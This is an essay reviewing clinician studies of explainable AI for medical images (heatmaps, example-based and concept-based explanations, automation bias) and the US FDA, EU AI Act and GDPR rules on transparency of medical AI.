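*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians judged or used explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-seven studies used attribution methods, mostly heatmaps. Eleven used example-based explanations, which show similar past cases or an altered version of the patient's image that would change the model's answer. Six used concept-based explanations, which name medical findings. Some studies used more than one kind.

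The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

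Decisions improved in 68% of studies and trust in 73%, but the figure for decisions includes studies that compared explained AI with no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. In one of the review's examples of a positive effect, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came before they saw any explanation. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that in the more rigorous studies, attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system but rarely their accuracy.

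The median study had only 10 participants, and 33 studies had 10 or fewer. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk, although these figures total one more than the number of studies. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. Only four studies tested explanations during real or nearly real patient care, and none followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on the model.

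### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

One of the low-risk studies separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training. The surgeons looked at up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether each glioma was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a heatmap and answered a third time.

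The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The model alone was correct on 88.0% of the scans, so the surgeons with heatmaps did about as well as the model.

The published counts of individual decisions also show what happened when the model was wrong.

| What the surgeon had seen | Correct when the model was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the model was wrong (89 decisions) |
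|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| Scan and prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The wrong predictions led surgeons to abandon eight correct answers. After they saw the heatmaps, the number of correct answers in these cases rose by only one.

Ud Din and colleagues point out that 31% of the decision changes prompted by heatmaps were wrong, but that is only 4 of 13 changes. More importantly, the heatmaps led surgeons to change only 13 of 759 decisions. The surgeons had already answered twice by then, which may have made them reluctant to change again.

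The researchers think the heatmaps failed because they marked regions without naming clinical features or giving reasons, so surgeons could not use them to recognise a wrong prediction. The researchers tested only SmoothGrad, which they had selected from 16 methods as the most faithful to the model, so another kind of heatmap might have helped more.

Of the 35 surgeons, 23 asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of scans, and five never asked. The surgeons were more likely to ask when the model disagreed with them.

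### Geneticists and facial photographs

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to look at 18 photographs of faces and choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each. After a first answer, 18 geneticists saw the model's predicted probabilities. The other 13 saw the same probabilities with heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth, both computed with DeepLIFT. Because the study used separate groups, each geneticist answered only twice per photograph.

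| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| When the model was wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Overall | +5.6 | +3.1 |

The groups were too small to show that explanations reduced the benefit, but there is no sign that they increased it. The overall figures also depend on the photographs, which the researchers chose so that a third of the predictions would be wrong. If only a tenth had been wrong and the other effects had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points without explanations and 11 with them.

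The explanations may have affected confidence. When the model was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the other group. When the model was right, confidence rose by 0.41 points with explanations and by 0.30 in the other group. Both changes are in the desired direction, but the differences between the groups are uncertain, and the extra doubt did not lead to better diagnoses.

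The geneticists rated the predictions somewhat useful, but gave the heatmaps an average of −0.44 on a scale from −2 to +2. Seven of the 11 who commented on the explained version said the tools had not helped. Ud Din and colleagues say this study found high satisfaction with the heatmaps, which does not match these ratings.

### Radiographers who saw the heatmap first

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the usual order by showing the explanation before the diagnosis. They showed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones X-rays of arms and hands, then a Grad-CAM heatmap, then the model's diagnosis with its confidence. The model was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

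| Participants' accuracy | Before any AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| When the model was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the model was right, participants improved only after they saw its diagnosis, not after the heatmap alone. Most of the decline in accuracy when the model was wrong came after the heatmap, before participants saw the diagnosis. A highlighted area can suggest an abnormality where there is none, or draw attention away from a real one. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, a statistically significant drop.

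When the model was wrong, students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers. Over the whole sequence, it dropped from 59.0% to 49.4% for students and from 68.6% to 64.3% for radiographers. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the heatmap (23.5% of the time, against 14.3%).

The experiment cannot show what a heatmap adds to a diagnosis, because no group received the diagnosis without one. Each participant was also allocated only three examinations, and 43% viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone rather than the specialist screen a hospital would use.

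### Dermatologists and named features

The best result for explanations comes from a system that named the skin features it detected. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 skin images each, half showing melanomas and half showing harmless moles. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw the images with the system's diagnosis. In the second, they also saw a written description of a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma or moles, and a marking of where it was on the image.

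Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The improvement amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

A serious weakness of the result is that everyone saw the explained version second, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the images again. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite concern radiology, and a second look might help even someone who had forgotten the first. Among the 25 dermatologists whose eye movements the researchers recorded, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which could be due to chance in such a small group.

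The design of the explanation may have mattered. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the system displayed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The new version displayed only the feature detected with the highest confidence. The new version also used a more accurate model, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the shorter explanation.

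Even if the explanations helped, they may not have been faithful. The network produces the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so a displayed feature may have had little to do with the diagnosis. The feature could still help a dermatologist by drawing her attention to something real on the skin.

The eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined a case more closely when they disagreed with the system. With explanations, their eyes stopped an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Closer attention to disagreements is sensible, but it means that cases get less scrutiny when the doctor and the system make the same mistake.

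### When the advice is wrong

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 deliberately gave clinicians biased advice. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw predictions alone, and the others also saw explanations based on the X-ray.

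Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but the true effect could range from a 7-point improvement to a 3-point worsening.

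According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations revealed the bias by showing that the model relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An AI expert might have recognised this as a fault, but the clinicians apparently did not, or did not know what to do about it. An accurate explanation can therefore expose a model's mistake without preventing clinicians from being misled by it.

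Later experiments have mostly confirmed that explanations do little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. The geneticists lost as much accuracy with DeepLIFT heatmaps as without them. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the system. In another experiment, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed a model's predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

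Better-looking heatmaps might not stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations that people had designed by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm could not account for the results. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

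An explanation can strengthen automation bias by making a wrong prediction look justified, for example when a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and its heatmap highlights the lungs. A more detailed explanation can make this worse by giving the doctor more reasons to believe the mistake. So far, researchers have better evidence that explanations fail to prevent automation bias than that they regularly increase it.

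### Trust and accuracy

Trust helps patients only if it rises for reliable predictions and falls for unreliable ones, yet many researchers count higher trust as a success. The neurosurgeons' average trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw figures for its accuracy. It was 6.6 after they had used the model's predictions and heatmaps for the whole set of scans, so the accuracy figures raised their trust more than the explanations did.

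The radiographers' trust fell during the experiment, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 for students and from 3.9 to 3.2 for qualified staff. This was reasonable, because the model was wrong about 9 of 21 examinations, but its wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses from hospital records and lists the factors behind each recommendation. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

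The researchers had adjusted this system's explanations until a panel of doctors agreed they made medical sense. That makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If the model had learned an unreasonable rule, adjusting the explanation could hide that rule from clinicians.

Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often rated their own understanding higher than they scored on a test of it.

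### Explanations that make doctors compare cases

Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for example-based explanations. They suggest that doctors have to compare similar patients with their own but can accept a heatmap at a glance. In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues (2024), 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most. In a later experiment, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust better matched the system's reliability.

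These results are promising, but they come from small groups. The largest study of example-based explanations, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), showed 118 participants either X-rays altered just enough to change a model's answer about pneumonia or heatmaps from one of two other methods. Participants who saw the altered X-rays scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they were not medical experts, and these higher scores are not evidence of better diagnoses.

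Example-based explanations can also make people too confident. Gallée and colleagues (2024) tested a model that explained its predictions with typical examples and named attributes. The explanations made six clinicians more confident in both its right and wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under attribution methods, although it is evidence against explanations based on examples and named attributes.

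Concept-based explanations have similar support. Three small studies tested explanations with radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI. Gulum and colleagues ran two of them, both using attribution methods. In one, ten radiologists did not become more accurate, and in the other, ten rated the explanations poorly. In the third study, by Hamm and colleagues (2023), seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on named findings. The studies also differed in other ways, so the kind of explanation may not fully account for the different results.

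### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some never tested wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the model more often will improve their accuracy, but the same explanation could do harm when the model is wrong.

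*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, has the same limitation. Experts diagnosed five cases, then judged a model's predictions and explanations. All five predictions were correct. In 71% of their responses, the experts accepted both the prediction and the explanation, in 14% they accepted only the prediction, and in 15% they rejected the prediction. The results show how often the experts agreed with the model, but not whether its explanations would help them notice a wrong prediction.

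The effect of AI advice can also depend on expertise. Junior clinicians gained more from the insulin system, while student radiographers lost more from wrong advice. Less experienced people may be more easily persuaded by advice, good or bad, which would explain both results. However, Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between dermatologists' experience and how much explanations helped them.

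The content of the explanation probably matters too. A heatmap on a brain tumour shows a neurosurgeon the location of a tumour she has already found, whereas a named feature of a skin lesion may be something a dermatologist has missed. This would explain why the dermatologists improved more clearly than the neurosurgeons, although viewing the skin images repeatedly could also have caused the difference.

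### Almost no evidence on multimodal models

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see how much a multimodal model relied on each kind of data. The neurosurgeons' model combined four MRI sequences but used no laboratory results or notes. The dermatologists saw no patient information except the image. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians saw each patient's laboratory results, symptoms and X-ray, but the explanations were based only on the X-ray.

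The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes one study, by Al-Bakri and colleagues (2025), of an Alzheimer's model that combined clinical data with brain imaging. The review lists it among the studies that measured understanding and trust, not those that measured decisions. The review covers only medical imaging, so it could have missed trials of models based mainly on health records.

The missing experiment would need patients whose scans and blood tests conflict. All the doctors would see the model's prediction, but only half would also see what it would have predicted without the blood tests. If this explanation helped, those doctors would be less likely to count the blood tests twice or overlook them. The experiment would also need patients for whom the model was wrong because it ignored one kind of data, since the explanation would be most valuable in those cases.

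## What regulators require medical AI to disclose

Laws on medical AI can create three different duties, which people often call by the same name, "transparency". A developer may have to disclose facts about a model, such as what data it learned from and how accurate it is for older patients. A developer may also have to let a professional review the basis of a recommendation, for example by showing a memory-clinic doctor which test scores a predicted risk depended on. And a hospital or company may have to explain a decision to the patient it affects. Meeting one duty does not meet the others. A doctor can't learn why the model put a patient's risk at 50% from a full description of the training data, and the patient may not understand the SHAP values that help the doctor.

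### The US exemption for decision-support software

In the United States, the FDA can demand evidence about software before it goes on sale only if the software counts as a medical device. Congress narrowed that category in 2016. Under section 360j(o) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
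2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the FDA's interpretation. The agency issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. It is not binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

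To meet the third criterion, the software must leave the judgement to the professional. It can list treatment options but cannot give a specific diagnosis or instruction. If only one option makes clinical sense, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it and meets the other criteria. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the new guidance with the 2022 version. The old version said that any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The FDA has dropped that statement and now says it would leave alone a tool that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. It would still regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic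 variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too strict with low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

### Why a model that reads scans is always a device

The first criterion depends on the type of data. The FDA counts CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, pathology and dermatology images as medical images, as well as ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. Even measuring a structure on a scan counts as analysis. A multimodal model that uses scans is therefore a device, however well it explains its outputs.

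In an FDA example similar to the memory clinic, software proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using her diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software, but will regulate it as a device if it also analyses PET scans.

The table gives more of the FDA's examples. Software in the middle column still has to meet the other three criteria.

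| Subject | Data that can qualify for the exemption | Data that make the software a device |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | A radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
| Heart rhythm | A clinician's note on a heart tracing | The tracing itself |
| Blood sugar | A single laboratory result | Readings from a continuous monitor |
| Genetics | BRCA1 status in the medical record | The patient's genetic sequence or list of variants |

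The distinction depends more on the form of the data than on the information they contain. Suppose a separate, cleared product measures the volume of the memory-clinic patient's hippocampus. A model that reads only that number might meet the first criterion, because the FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information if people use them in line with the device's labelling. A model that measured the same volume from the scan would not meet the criterion.

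How a product combines its data could also affect which of its functions the FDA can regulate. If a product has several functions, the statute bars the FDA from regulating the exempt ones as devices, although the agency may assess how they affect the others. In a late-fusion product, one model could analyze the scan and a separate function could combine the result with the patient's records. That separate function might be exempt. An intermediate-fusion model has no separate function to exempt.

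The result resembles a compromise between the Explanation View and the Validation View that Holm described. Software that reads records can avoid FDA review if a doctor can check its reasoning, but software that reads scans needs to satisfy the FDA whatever explanation it offers. One argument for treating them differently is Cinà and colleagues' point that doctors can check explanations of records more easily than heatmaps. In its guidance, the FDA notes only that it has regulated image software as a device for many years.

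### What a professional must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give professionals the following information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the data and study results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

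Most of this describes the software in general, and only the last item concerns one patient. However, the FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient. Software that follows a clinical guideline, for example, could show which of the guideline's criteria the patient meets.

The FDA comes closest to asking for attributions in an example about breast screening. The software reads a patient's records, including the findings from her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still treat it as a device because it does not adequately disclose which data it considers, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show the key variables behind its recommendations. A list of SHAP values might fix the last failing, but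 so might a simpler ranking or a readable model. The FDA judges the three failings together, so the example does not show whether leaving out the key variables would be enough on its own for the FDA to treat the software as a device.

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA also cites automation bias, because people are more likely to follow a machine's advice when they have to act quickly. Software for emergency stroke teams therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, even if it reads only text.

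A developer who relied on a language model to flag missing data could fail to meet the FDA's recommendation, since the open-weight models in Kamalov's study often did not flag missing tests.

Gonzalez and Newberger find that the FDA now expects less detailed disclosure than it did in 2022. Developers can summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user, and the FDA advises them to avoid information overload. This helps companies protect their technology, and it also makes it easier for them to describe a neural network in general terms without showing how it reached a particular result.

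### What the FDA asks of devices

A multimodal model that reads scans falls under the rules for devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that an AI device's labelling state that the product uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and give its accuracy for important groups of patients. The labelling should also describe the data behind the model and its known limitations. If losing an input could stop the device from producing a result, the labelling should explain how the loss affects performance. Developers can put this information on a model card, a short standard summary, but don't have to.

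A developer can disclose all of this accurately and completely without explaining any single prediction. The FDA gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users may be able to turn on or off, and asks developers to explain any such display in the labelling, but it does not ask for one on every device.

The FDA also says that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but warns that poorly designed or unvalidated ones could "significantly mislead users". It recommends that companies test these tools but does not name a test. It refers to validation for the "target user group", which a company could take to mean checking that clinicians understand the display. That check could miss a heatmap that marks regions the model did not use, because clinicians could still understand it.

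The agency accepts that while a user can follow a simple decision tree, it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network so that a user completely understands its recommendations. Companies that rely on information to control a risk should show that users can find, understand and apply that information when making clinical decisions. The FDA adds that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. For instance, if a model often misses strokes in younger patients, a warning in the manual might not make the model safe.

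Regulators in Canada and the UK take a similar position. Their joint principles with the US FDA, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, define a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result and "explainability" as how well a person can understand that logic. The principles treat both as parts of transparency, but recommend sharing the logic only when it is available and easy to understand. A company with an opaque model can therefore follow them by disclosing other facts, such as the model's accuracy and limitations.

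### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes the language models that write reports. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy. The page lists the paper's main topics as risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, and does not list explanation as a separate topic.

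The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid for rating risk. One axis is how far the software directs or takes action, and the other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that the evidence the FDA expects would depend on a product's place in the grid, and that evaluating the product would resemble clinician credentialing. Both ideas have more to do with testing a model than explaining it.

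Many companies will build their products on a language model that another company trained, and the paper is clearer about who is responsible in these cases. Covington reports that the maker of the finished device has to evaluate it. The developer of the underlying model could choose to file information about that model with the FDA, which device makers could then refer to with permission. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device's sponsor would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

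Presumably, then, a company that used someone else's language model to turn SHAP values into a report for doctors would be responsible for mistakes in that report. This could be difficult if the model changed after the company tested it, and the FDA has asked how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. It has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if monitoring afterwards were stronger.

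Covington's main criticism is that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and formal guidance could be years away. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little practice to learn from in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act

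The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The duties for such products were due to start on August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports the new timetable.

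Article 13 covers what the developer must tell the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". That qualification suggests a system can be lawful without a tool that explains each prediction. A stricter reading is possible, because a hospital may be unable to interpret some outputs properly without such a tool.

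Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one consideration but doesn't name any.

A heatmap could be such a tool, but having one would not show that the oversight was effective. In a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, heatmaps did little to help neurosurgeons catch a model's mistakes. A developer who took Article 14 seriously would need evidence that clinicians using the system notice its mistakes.

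Articles 13 and 14 help the hospital and its staff, while Article 86 lets people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

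However, this right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. A patient whose doctor relies on a model that reads her brain scan therefore usually has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The duty in Article 26 to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them also covers only Annex III systems.

Annex III does list some systems used in health care, namely those that sort emergency patients by urgency, those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and those that set health insurance prices. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation of why an emergency department made her wait, but not of why a model classified her tumour as malignant. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start earlier, on December 2, 2027.

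### Data protection and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Ankolekar noted that patients may fall outside these safeguards because a clinician usually makes the final decision.

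The EU Court of Justice has made that limit less certain. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a model's risk score. But a doctor who examines the patient and weighs other evidence relies less on a score than a lender who rarely departs from one.

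The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. A company that objects because of trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

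If this right applied to the memory-clinic patient, the clinic might tell her that the model estimated her risk at 50% but would have estimated 30% if her genotype had been average. A list of SHAP values would not reliably give her this information, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies.

The ruling therefore favours a type of explanation that several critics of attributions also recommend. Such an explanation still describes only the model. Even if a better memory score would have lowered her estimate, memory training might not protect her from dementia.

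### Could a poor explanation satisfy the rules?

None of these laws or FDA documents requires a particular explanation method, such as DeepSHAP, Grad-CAM or attention maps. They describe what people should be able to do with the information, such as review a recommendation, interpret an output or understand a decision. A developer could meet those aims with a readable model, a comparison of the model's output on different data or, for many devices, good instructions and test results. Even US lenders, who must give specific reasons for refusing credit, do not have to use a particular tool to produce them.

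Where the rules require an explanation, a false one should not satisfy them. Under the US exemption, a professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and she cannot do that if the software names variables that had no influence on it. The EU Court likewise asks for the principles actually applied. Both standards require some faithfulness, although neither uses the word.

In practice, a poor explanation could easily go undetected. Software that meets the US exemption does not need FDA review before sale, so the developer is the first to judge whether its explanation is good enough. The FDA's guidance on the exemption mentions usability testing but no test of whether the listed variables influenced the model. A doctor who sees a plausible list of laboratory values cannot easily tell that the model relied on something else. The risk is greatest for opaque models that use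 only records, because a convincing explanation may help exempt them from the review that could have revealed its flaws.

For models that read scans, the rules may instead give companies a reason to leave out heatmaps. A company that adds a heatmap has to validate it and describe it in the labelling, but may meet the rules without one unless clinicians need it to use the device safely.
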